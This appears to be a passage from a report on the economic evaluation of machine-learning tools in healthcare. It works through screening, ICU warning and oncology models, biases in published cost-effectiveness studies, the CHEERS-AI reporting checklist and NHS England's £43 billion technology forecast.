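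The UK result depends much more on the price of a reading. Hill and Roadevin put it at £25.11, more than ten times the Swedish figure, and the cost of AI at £5.91 per mammogram, including £3.89 for computer systems, oversight and staff time. At these prices, replacing a reader saves money almost regardless of what happens to patients. Their reading cost allows for locum staff and for settling disagreements, which may explain part of the gap. But Lyth and colleagues think a British reading costs about as much as an outside company charges in Sweden, which is €4.80, or a little over £4. At that price, AI would cost more than the reading it replaces. Hill and Roadevin report testing a doubled AI cost, but testing a lower reading cost would have been more useful.

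The health gains are tiny. Replacing both readers with AI gains each woman the equivalent of about 47 minutes of full health, and the confidence interval includes a loss. Even the largest loss in that interval would be valued at only about £15 at £20,000 per QALY, compared with a saving of £160, so AI alone would still be cost-effective in the model if it slightly harmed women's health.

The small QALY gains are also hard to reconcile with the model's count of deaths. Adding AI to two human readers prevents 54 cancer deaths per 100,000 women but adds only 23 QALYs, less than half a QALY per death avoided. A woman who avoids dying of breast cancer would normally gain several years, even after discounting. At four QALYs per death avoided, the cost would fall from the published £317,423 per QALY to about £34,000, still above the £20,000 threshold but much closer to it.

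In Singapore, replacing both radiologists with AI saves S$30 per mammogram but raises overall costs. AI alone has a specificity of 89.3%, compared with 95.4% for two radiologists, so false alarms rise from 1,761 to 4,097 per 10,000 women, and the additional tests cost more than the radiologists did. Goh and colleagues report a cost of S$18,743 per QALY for AI alone compared with two radiologists, and find that AI with one radiologist is the most cost-effective option.

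Compared with the next best alternative, AI with one radiologist, AI alone costs about S$29,700 per extra QALY. This is below the S$50,000 threshold that Goh and colleagues use, so AI alone is the better choice by their standard. A small fall in its specificity could change that, since specificity affects their results more than any other input.

The US evaluation found that AI was not worth its cost. Andersen and colleagues added a tool called Saige-Dx to screening with three-dimensional mammograms every two years from age 40 to 74. Per 1,000 women, the tool prevented 49 false alarms and 0.13 deaths from breast cancer. It cost $303,279 per QALY, and in 98% of simulations it was not cost-effective at a threshold of $100,000 per QALY.

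AuntMinnie's *Study finds AI not cost-effective for breast cancer screening* reports that AI increased diagnoses of in situ cancer by 21%, and that treating these cancers made AI poor value on average at any price. At $5 a scan, it was cost-effective in only 36% of simulations. AI's effect on in situ diagnoses is uncertain, but the increase in MASAI was larger, at 51%, so the US result is hard to dismiss as too pessimistic on this point.

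### Colonoscopy: one procedure, two uses

During a colonoscopy, AI can point out growths that the doctor might miss. Doctors can remove adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer, so finding more of them should prevent disease, not just detect it earlier. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, one US model estimates a saving of $57 per person screened, with 7,194 fewer cases of bowel cancer and 2,089 fewer deaths nationwide. The model assumes that the extra detection seen in trials continues through repeated rounds of screening and prevents cancer in the long run.

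A European modelling study found only small and uncertain reductions in bowel cancer over ten years. The extra adenomas that AI finds may be ones that would rarely have become dangerous, in which case removing them adds cost with little benefit. In a third model, AI is cost-effective if it raises the share of colonoscopies that find an adenoma from 26% to at least 30%, a share that a hospital can measure before and after a pilot. Doctors who already find many adenomas have less to gain, so it may make sense to buy the tool only for those who find few.

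Software can also predict which growths are harmless, so that the doctor can leave them in place. El Arab and Al Moosa describe a study by Mori and colleagues that compared this approach with removing every growth and sending it to a laboratory. The approach reduced the cost of the procedure by 18.9% in Japan. This saving comes from avoiding removals and laboratory tests, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of cancers prevented decades later. The main risk is that the software misclassifies a dangerous growth as harmless.

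### A death warning in South Korean intensive care

VitalCare-Mortality Score, a tool from the South Korean company AITRICS, estimates an intensive care patient's risk of dying within the next six hours. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, compared it with usual care in a lifetime model. The tool correctly flags 55.1% of the patients it should, and the model assumes that a correct flag reduces the risk of death by 15%. The formula is:

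risk of death with the tool = usual risk × (0.551 × 0.85 + 0.449) = usual risk × 0.917

Deaths in intensive care therefore fall by about 8%. The tool costs about $6,200 per QALY, well below the South Korean threshold of $29,600.

Lee and colleagues took the 15% reduction from studies of intensive care units where specialist doctors worked on site or monitored patients remotely. Nobody has measured it in patients flagged by the tool. The specialists could examine a patient's records and change the treatment, which an alert can't do. The model includes the benefit of better staffing but leaves out the pay of any extra staff and any separate cost of responding to false alarms.

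The developer supplied the price of about $890 per admission. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (Gao, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that such sources are common. The price is unlikely to be the main problem here. It equals about 16 days of electronic monitoring at the rates South Korean insurance pays on ordinary wards, and the tool would still meet the threshold at $4,840.

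That break-even price implies a gain of about 0.17 QALY per monitored admission, or two months of full health. The gain is so large because intensive care patients often die, and each survivor may live for years. This is also why the tool remains cost-effective under pessimistic assumptions, such as a correct flag reducing the risk of death by only 5%. The most important doubt is whether the tool saves any lives at all, which these tests can't resolve. That would take a randomised trial, which could be well worth funding because so much is at stake in each admission.

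### Sepsis and the value of a shorter stay

Ericson and colleagues (2022) modelled a year of care for patients at risk of sepsis in Swedish intensive care units. They estimated that a machine-learning tool for early detection would save about €76 per patient compared with ordinary diagnosis by doctors and laboratory tests, as El Arab and Al Moosa report. In the model, patients do better because treatment starts sooner, and they spend less time in intensive care.

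The saving of €76 per patient is small compared with the cost of a bed. If a day in intensive care costs €2,000, for example, €76 pays for about 55 minutes. A slight error in the predicted length of stay could turn the saving into a loss. Shorter stays, like saved staff time, save cash only if the hospital then spends less, for example by staffing fewer beds.

An evaluation that claims a saving from shorter hospital stays should be judged first on whether the tool shortens them. Earlier detection isn't enough to show this, because doctors may already be treating many of the patients the tool flags.

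### Preventing emergency care in cancer patients

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients Following Systemic Therapy* (Keller, Schuessler and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a model that predicts which cancer patients will need emergency or unplanned hospital care within 180 days of starting treatment such as chemotherapy. The study used records from 20,556 patients at a US cancer centre to compare usual care with a planned service in which nurses and other clinicians contact the patients the model flags.

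The calculation starts with 2,177 new patients a year, about 404 of whom need acute care. The tool flags 84% of those who need acute care, or 340. Keller and colleagues assume that staff prevent 35% of the flagged cases, or 119 a year. They count each prevented case as a saving of $17,032, the average cost of care over 180 days for a patient who needed acute care. The tool costs $1 million in the first year and $200,000 in each later year, plus $112,765 a year for staff.

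These figures give a saving of about $0.9 million in the first year and $1.7 million in each later year, or about $9.5 million over six years. The paper instead reports $31.11 million, the result of adding up the running totals at the end of each year, which counts the first year's saving six times. The same mistake explains why it reports 2,499 patients spared acute care, when 119 a year for six years is 714.

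There is a second problem with the value of each case. Patients who didn't need acute care still cost $9,591 over the same 180 days, so the difference is only $7,441. Correcting for both problems changes the result considerably:

| | As published | Each year counted once | Each year counted once, and only the difference in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients spared acute care in six years | 2,499 | 714 | 714 |
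| First year | $0.91 million saved | $0.91 million saved | $0.23 million lost |
| Six years | $31.11 million saved | $9.5 million saved | $2.6 million saved |

Even $7,441 may be too high an estimate of the value of a prevented case, because the patients who needed acute care tended to have more advanced cancer and would probably have cost more anyway. But it could also be too low, because the cost data exclude hospitals' facility fees, which can be a large part of the bill for an admission.

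The 35% figure, which matters just as much, comes from research on how many acute care visits are preventable in principle. No one has shown that staff can prevent that many by calling patients whom a model flags. If they prevented half as many, the corrected six-year saving would disappear. With a specificity of 51%, the tool also flags more than half of all patients, including about 870 a year who would not have needed acute care. A hospital might do nearly as well by offering the calls to everyone and saving the cost of the tool.

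### Replacing work, finding disease and issuing warnings

The assumptions that could overturn these results differ according to what the tool does:

| Use and country | Source of the effect | Period covered | What could overturn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening, Singapore | accuracy of the software and graders | 1 year | a different cost for needless referrals |
| Breast screening, Sweden | early results of a randomised trial | lifetime | extra cancers that don't replace interval cancers |
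| Breast screening, UK | trial with paired readings | lifetime | a lower price for a human reading |
| Breast screening, Singapore | validation studies | 50 years | a change in specificity |
| Breast screening, US | published accuracy figures | lifetime | fewer extra in situ cancers |
| Intensive care, South Korea | studies of specialist staffing | lifetime | no fall in deaths after a flag |
| Sepsis, Sweden | model of earlier detection | 1 year | stays that don't get shorter |
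| Acute care in cancer, US | estimates of preventable visits | 6 years | fewer prevented visits |

Cost-effectiveness is easiest to show for tools that replace paid work. Such a tool doesn't have to improve health; it has to be about as accurate as the people it replaces and cost less than their time, and a hospital can check both within months. El Arab and Al Moosa describe a model of a tuberculosis clinic in Karachi in which software that reads chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test reduced diagnostic costs by 19% to 37%. Such savings don't transfer well between countries, because wages and test prices vary while the software may cost about the same everywhere.

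A tool that finds disease can be worth much more if treatment helps the extra patients it finds. CaRi-Heart's model shows good value largely because statins are cheap and large trials have measured their effect. Similar reasoning applies to software that selects people in the UK for atrial fibrillation testing, which looks for an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke. El Arab and Al Moosa report that Hill and colleagues put the software's cost at £4,847 to £5,544 per QALY. In breast screening, however, some of the extra patients have cancers that would never have harmed them, and a more sensitive tool may find more of those too. Economists therefore need to know which extra cases a tool finds, as well as how many.

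Warning tools have the weakest evidence, although their results can look as good as those of other tools. Preventing a death or hospital stay is worth so much that a tool needs only a small effect to justify its price. None of the three hospital evaluations here measured that effect in patients treated after a warning. The Wisconsin study of the opioid screener did follow real patients, but it was unclear whether the alerts had caused the fall in readmissions. Before paying for a warning tool, a hospital should ask for a trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the warnings, or run one itself while it introduces the tool ward by ward.

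The same software can also fall into more than one of these groups. In the UK breast screening model, it saves £31 per woman when it replaces one of the two readers and adds £73 when it is used alongside both. A hospital that buys a tool to replace work but continues to do that work will pay for both.

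## How far the published results can be trusted

Most published evaluations conclude that ML tools are worth their cost. In *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 48 evaluations, published up to November 2023, of tools that tailor decisions to individual patients. The tool saved money in 26 of the 46 main ICERs they extracted and was cost-effective by the study's own threshold in another 15, so 89% were favourable. Teali, Kolasa and colleagues reported a similar share in *Economic Value of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, presented at a conference in May 2026. Of 30 studies that reported an ICER, 27 found the tool cost-effective from at least one perspective or in at least one scenario.

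A favourable result in "at least one scenario" is easy to obtain. If an evaluation tests five independent scenarios and each has a 30% chance of a favourable result, the chance of at least one is 83%. Real scenarios share most of their inputs, so the chance is lower, but a hospital still needs to know whether the result holds in the scenario that resembles its own wards. The two totals are also not independent evidence, because the reviews searched overlapping years and probably count some of the same studies.

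Economists have more reason to evaluate promising tools than hopeless ones, so a high share of favourable results doesn't prove bias. But 89% is high even compared with genomic medicine, where the share was 67% in an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite.

The evidence behind these totals is much less impressive. In *Technological Maturity and Cost-Effectiveness of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Godoy Junior, Boverhof and colleagues reviewed 117 studies published up to April 2025, most of which had favourable results. In 63% of the studies, the tool was at level 4 or 5 on a nine-level scale of readiness for clinical use and had undergone little testing in ordinary care. Only 28% of the studies included implementation costs, and 57% reported operating costs.

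The missing costs matter most when the net benefit is small. In Zhang and colleagues' review, the median tool saves $26 per person and adds 0.006 QALY, about two days of full health. The median net monetary benefit is $212 when a QALY is valued at the country's yearly income per person. The software itself typically costs about $10 per person, so the missing costs would have to be about 20 times that to cancel a typical benefit. For the typical tool, an overestimated health gain is probably a bigger problem than missing costs. In the least favourable quarter of results, however, the benefit is $18 or less, and modest installation costs could cancel it.

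### How errors combine

Suppose an economist evaluates the invented tool, which really costs £14,000 per QALY, and gets some of the inputs wrong:

| Error | Total cost | QALYs | Reported ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £1.4 million | 100 | £14,000 |
| Leaves out the start-up cost | £1.0 million | 100 | £10,000 |
| Uses a laboratory sensitivity of 90% instead of the real 80% | £1.4 million | 112.5 | £12,400 |
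| Assumes clinicians act on every flag instead of half | £1.4 million | 200 | £7,000 |
| All three | £1.0 million | 225 | £4,400 |

None of these three errors would change the decision about this tool, which is worth buying anyway. But if they had the same proportional effect on a tool that really costs £60,000 per QALY, that tool would appear to cost about £19,000 and pass a £20,000 threshold.

Accuracy figures from laboratory tests of these tools tend to be too high because researchers often test on clean images and complete records, sometimes from the hospital that supplied the training data. On a ward, blood results arrive late and some scans are blurred. None of the 34 studies in Teali and colleagues' review reported how the patients in the training data differed from the patients hospitals would use the tool on, so readers can't judge how far accuracy might fall.

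Assuming that everyone follows the tool's advice can distort results more, as the table shows, and economists check this assumption less often. Zhang and colleagues found that 40 of 50 sets of results accounted for the tool's accuracy, but only 6 accounted for clinicians or patients not following its advice. Estimates that did had a net monetary benefit about $1,200 per person lower. A lower benefit makes sense, but the confidence interval runs from $2,821 lower to $421 higher, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

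### Comparators, funders and unpublished studies

A weak comparator can make a tool look like good value even if every input is correct. Suppose the invented group could use a simple paper score that costs £300,000 over five years and adds 60 QALYs. The ML tool still costs £14,000 per QALY compared with current care, but compared with the score it costs an extra £1.1 million for 40 more QALYs, or £27,500 per QALY. The group should choose the score because it has the higher net monetary benefit, £900,000 against £600,000.

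The choice of comparator is one of the better-supported sources of bias in the literature. Zhang and colleagues found that net monetary benefit was $665 per person lower (95% confidence interval $174 to $1,157) when economists compared the tool with the best alternative or another new technology instead of standard care or nothing. They judged that 35% of the model-based studies were at high risk of bias because those studies hadn't used the best alternative as the comparator.

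Developer funding can influence a result through choices such as the comparator, the price and the assumed effect. Evaluations with for-profit funding reported a net monetary benefit $248 higher per person than those with public or charitable funding. The interval around that difference runs from $972 lower to $1,469 higher, which is compatible with a large bias or none, though Zhang and colleagues find the difference concerning. Checking where the price and the health gain came from is more useful than knowing who funded the evaluation.

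Selective publication is harder to detect because readers can't see the missing studies. If 60 of 100 completed evaluations are favourable, and journals publish all 60 but only 8 of the other 40, 88% of published evaluations will be favourable. Nobody knows the real numbers. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, has warned that hospitals' own quick evaluations vary widely in quality and are rarely published, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Some of those evaluations may be favourable, but a hospital has little reason to write a paper about an expensive tool it has cancelled.

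A narrow uncertainty analysis doesn't change the main estimate but makes it look more certain than it should. If the economist assumes that clinicians act on every flag and varies only the tool's sensitivity, from 78% to 82%, the ICER ranges from about £6,800 to £7,200, far below the true figure of £14,000.

### Errors that make a tool look worse

Some common choices make a tool look worse than it is. An evaluation covering only one year charges the whole start-up cost to that year. For the invented tool, this gives £30,000 per QALY even if clinicians use it fully from the first day. In Zhang and colleagues' review, 14 of the 50 sets of results covered three years or less. An economist can also underrate a tool by assuming that the human experts it is compared with never make mistakes, as in one evaluation of eye screening in Shanghai, or by testing a version that its supplier has since improved.

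A health-service perspective also usually makes a tool look less cost-effective, because it leaves out benefits such as an earlier return to work. Net monetary benefit was $1,299 per person lower from this perspective than from society's, although the difference could be due to chance. The bias checklist that Zhang and colleagues used counts any perspective narrower than society's as a high risk of bias, even though NICE requires the health-service perspective. Of the model-based studies, 75% failed that item. A "high risk of bias" therefore doesn't always mean that the results are too favourable, and Zhang and colleagues go too far in treating these ratings as confirmation that they are.

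Evaluating a tool early in its development could distort the result in either direction, because the tool might improve before launch or fail when it is first used on a real ward. In the review, the median net monetary benefit was $530 for early evaluations and $130 for evaluations of tools close to the market, but this difference could be due to chance.

On balance, the published results are probably too favourable. Errors in opposite directions won't necessarily cancel out, and the most common omissions, implementation costs and clinicians' compliance, both make a tool look better than it is. The reviews don't establish how large this bias is. Their statistics can also mislead. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, each extra dollar of software cost is associated with $2.94 more net monetary benefit, but paying more for a tool doesn't make it more valuable. One genomic tool that costs $597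 per person and has a very high estimated benefit may explain much of this association.

### Cancer screening and radiology

Reviews of narrower fields also report favourable results with weak support. *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations* (2026) covers 17 studies of AI used to screen for or diagnose eight types of cancer. The main analyses suggested that the tools were cost-effective, but the sensitivity analyses gave inconsistent results.

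Several models in these cancer studies lacked a half-cycle correction, which allows for patients changing health states partway through a cycle instead of all at its start or end. Without it, a model with yearly cycles can misdate a death by six months on average. The error affects patients with and without the tool, so it partly cancels out. Missing subgroup analyses are more serious for a buyer, because a tool may be good value for some patients but not for others.

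AuntMinnieEurope's *Week in Review* reports that nearly all of the 31 radiology evaluations in one review found the tool cost-effective, but only two met a high standard of evidence. Another review, led by the radiologist Isabel Molwitz and described in RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, found the evidence sparse, incomplete and often unrepresentative of real conditions. Molwitz concludes that there is "no universal AI dividend" and that a tool's value depends on where and how a hospital uses it.

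*A systematic review of economic evidence of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Van Kessel, 2026) is more positive. The better studies show potential, and in randomised trials AI frequently improves outcomes or matches current care. But the review found that the evidence can't yet support claims of savings in the hundreds of billions. Some tools are good value in some hospitals, but that doesn't justify extrapolating their savings to a whole country.

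### What the CHEERS-AI checklist adds

CHEERS-AI is a checklist of what economists should report when they evaluate an AI tool. Elvidge and colleagues started from the 28 items of a general checklist, CHEERS 2022, added detail about AI to eight of them and wrote ten new ones. They chose the items through three rounds of surveys, which 58 people answered in the first round and 31 in the last. These are some of the most useful additions:

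| What the economist has to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool directs care or leaves the decision to its user | the benefit may depend on clinicians following its advice |
| Which version the study evaluated, and whether it can change | the hospital may be buying a different version |
| What the price includes, and any further costs of implementation and maintenance | missing costs lower the ICER |
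| Where the estimated effect on outcomes comes from | accuracy alone doesn't improve health |
| How patients in the training data differ from those in the studies of its effect | accuracy may not carry over |
| How features of the AI add to uncertainty | the usual analysis may leave them out |

The item on price addresses a surprisingly basic omission in some studies, which leave out the cost of the AI itself. In a budget-impact study described by El Arab and Al Moosa, Szymanski and colleagues forecast that using software to choose people for atrial fibrillation tests would save the NHS about £80.4 million over three years. Elvidge and colleagues cite this study as one that doesn't capture the cost of the AI. A national fee of about £27 million a year would cancel the forecast saving.

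Few studies come close to meeting the CHEERS-AI checklist. Von Gerich, Helenius and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the economic aspects of machine learning applications in healthcare*, checked 18 studies of tools that health services had put into use against it. On average, the studies covered 64.1% of the economic items but only 21.3% of the AI-specific ones. This test is harsh because only nine of the 18 were economic evaluations, and many researchers could not have followed a checklist that didn't exist until 2024.

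Some missing items are not faults. None of the studies in Teali and colleagues' review modelled how the tool learns over time, but the CHEERS-AI item on this applies only to tools that do learn, and Elvidge and colleagues knew of no health tool that had become more effective this way. Failure to describe the patients in the training data is a much better reason to doubt a result.

A study can satisfy the CHEERS-AI reporting checklist by clearly stating the assumption that clinicians follow every flag, but its ICER will still be wrong if they don't. The Wisconsin study of the opioid screener itemised the tool's start-up cost but left it out of the published ratio. Full reporting is still valuable because it lets readers recalculate the ratio, but it can't make up for trials that were never run or studies that were never published.

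Journals also have to enforce the checklist. In their editorial *Reporting standards for economic evaluations of artificial intelligence interventions*, Sagoo and Richardson (2024) encouraged authors to consider it when submitting to their journal, but did not make it a condition of publication. Zhang and colleagues want economists to agree on common methods as well as reporting. Shared methods would do more to prevent weak comparators, though a fixed set could suit some tools badly.

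### Forecast savings and measured savings

The best test of a forecast is to compare it with what happens after a hospital starts using the tool. The Swedish breast screening model did badly on this test. Its projected savings depended on AI roughly halving the number of interval cancers, but the final trial results showed a fall of only 12%.

AI tools can come into wide use before anyone tests the forecasts of their cost-effectiveness, as has happened in stroke care. Van Leeuwen and colleagues modelled software that helps radiologists find blocked arteries in the brain, and estimated savings of $156 per patient and about $11 million a year across the NHS. US regulators have cleared more than 30 AI tools for stroke, and thousands of hospitals use them. But according to *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, no published study has prospectively measured both the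 tools' costs and their QALY gains in practice.

Forecasts are especially fragile when they extrapolate from a small study to a whole country. A study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital in London estimated that giving AI scribes to more than 11,000 emergency clinicians in England could make room for more than 9,000 extra consultations a day, or nearly six per clinician per week, according to Digital Health Insights. In the comparison of clinicians at five US hospitals, scribe users saw only half a patient more a week than the others. Emergency departments work differently, so this doesn't refute the forecast. But the forecast measures capacity rather than actual consultations, and the US figure shows how much of the saved time can go to other things.

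Measured savings can also mislead. Kessler and colleagues reported that an AI system for managing medication saved a Californian health plan $14 million a year and returned $12.40 for every dollar spent, according to El Arab and Al Moosa. The study was a retrospective, non-randomised analysis of 2,150 high-risk patients. Patients selected because they have been very ill often cost less the following year anyway. A good comparison group can correct for this but is difficult to choose, and a reported return this large needs confirmation from a randomised trial.

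An average saving can also hide big differences between hospitals. One example is the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which links hospitals' data but is not itself an ML tool. Digital Health's *NHS productivity data to track trusts' digital and tech adoption* cites a Financial Times analysis which suggests that a small number of hospitals account for much of the fall in waiting lists credited to the platform. If so, the average poorly predicts the results for a hospital that has yet to join.

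### The NHS's £43 billion forecast

The same problems affect decisions about very large sums. In July 2026, the government said that investing up to £10 billion in NHS technology would produce £41 billion in benefits over a decade. NHS England's *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology* (2026) raised the forecast to £43 billion in August and showed how it divides between programmes, most of which go well beyond AI:

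| Programme | Forecast benefit | Confidence applied to each benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Services for patients, including the NHS App | £15.9 billion | 20% to 95% |
| Frontline productivity, including AI scribes | £15.3 billion | 2% to 30% |
| Connected care, including a single patient record | £5.7 billion | 5% to 70% |
| Core infrastructure | £4.8 billion | 30% to 90% |
| Federated Data Platform | £0.8 billion | 20% to 70% |
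| Operational excellence | £0.7 billion | 10% to 90% |
| Cyber security | £0.1 billion | 60% |

The confidence percentages reduce each benefit, so a £100 million benefit with 30% confidence counts as £30 million. No frontline productivity benefit has a confidence above 30%, so the £15.3 billion must have been at least £51 billion before the reductions. These reductions may be cautious, but assessors and workshops set the percentages, so the total depends on their judgement of how far to reduce a very large initial estimate. If the right percentages were half as high, the total would fall by about £7.7 billion.

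Most of the frontline benefits are staff time, which NHS England values at the cost of employing the staff. It rightly doesn't count any of this as cash that hospitals can spend elsewhere, so comparing the £43 billion with the £10 billion as if both were cash would be misleading.

The BMJ's *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence* contrasts the programme with new medicines, which go through regulatory approval and NICE assessment, and are expected to have randomised trials, before widespread use. It reports that much of the gain is supposed to come from AI scribes and an AI triage tool in the NHS App. NHS England itself says the evidence for these two is weaker than for the rest of the portfolio. Its published breakdown doesn't show how much of the £43 billion depends on them, so outsiders can't work out how much would remain if the two tools fell short.

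NHS England replies that patients expect it to adopt such technology quickly, and that the Treasury's appraisal rules require unrealistic certainty at the start of a digital project. This is partly right, because it would be unreasonable to run a drug-style trial of every software update, and a hospital can stop using an AI scribe more easily than it can undo an operation. But uncertainty at the start is a reason to buy in stages and measure the effect.

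The King's Fund, a health policy charity, welcomed the government's plan to measure benefits as the programmes proceed, but warned of limited evidence on how much productivity the NHS can realistically gain. Real-time data will show how often staff use the tools, but to measure what they save, NHS England also needs a comparison with similar hospitals that don't have the tools yet.

NHS England has little time to check the forecast benefits, because scribes are already spreading through GP practices, outpatient clinics and emergency departments (Shand and Morris, 2026, *Ambient voice technology in health care*). Most of the promised benefit would come much later. An earlier internal plan forecast £36.6 billion in benefits over ten years, with only £8.2 billion in the first four, according to Digital Health's *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment*. If NHS England waits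 for the later benefits before checking the forecast, it will have spent most of the money. It could instead choose at random which hospitals get the next scribes first, then compare them with the rest to correct its estimate within a year or two.
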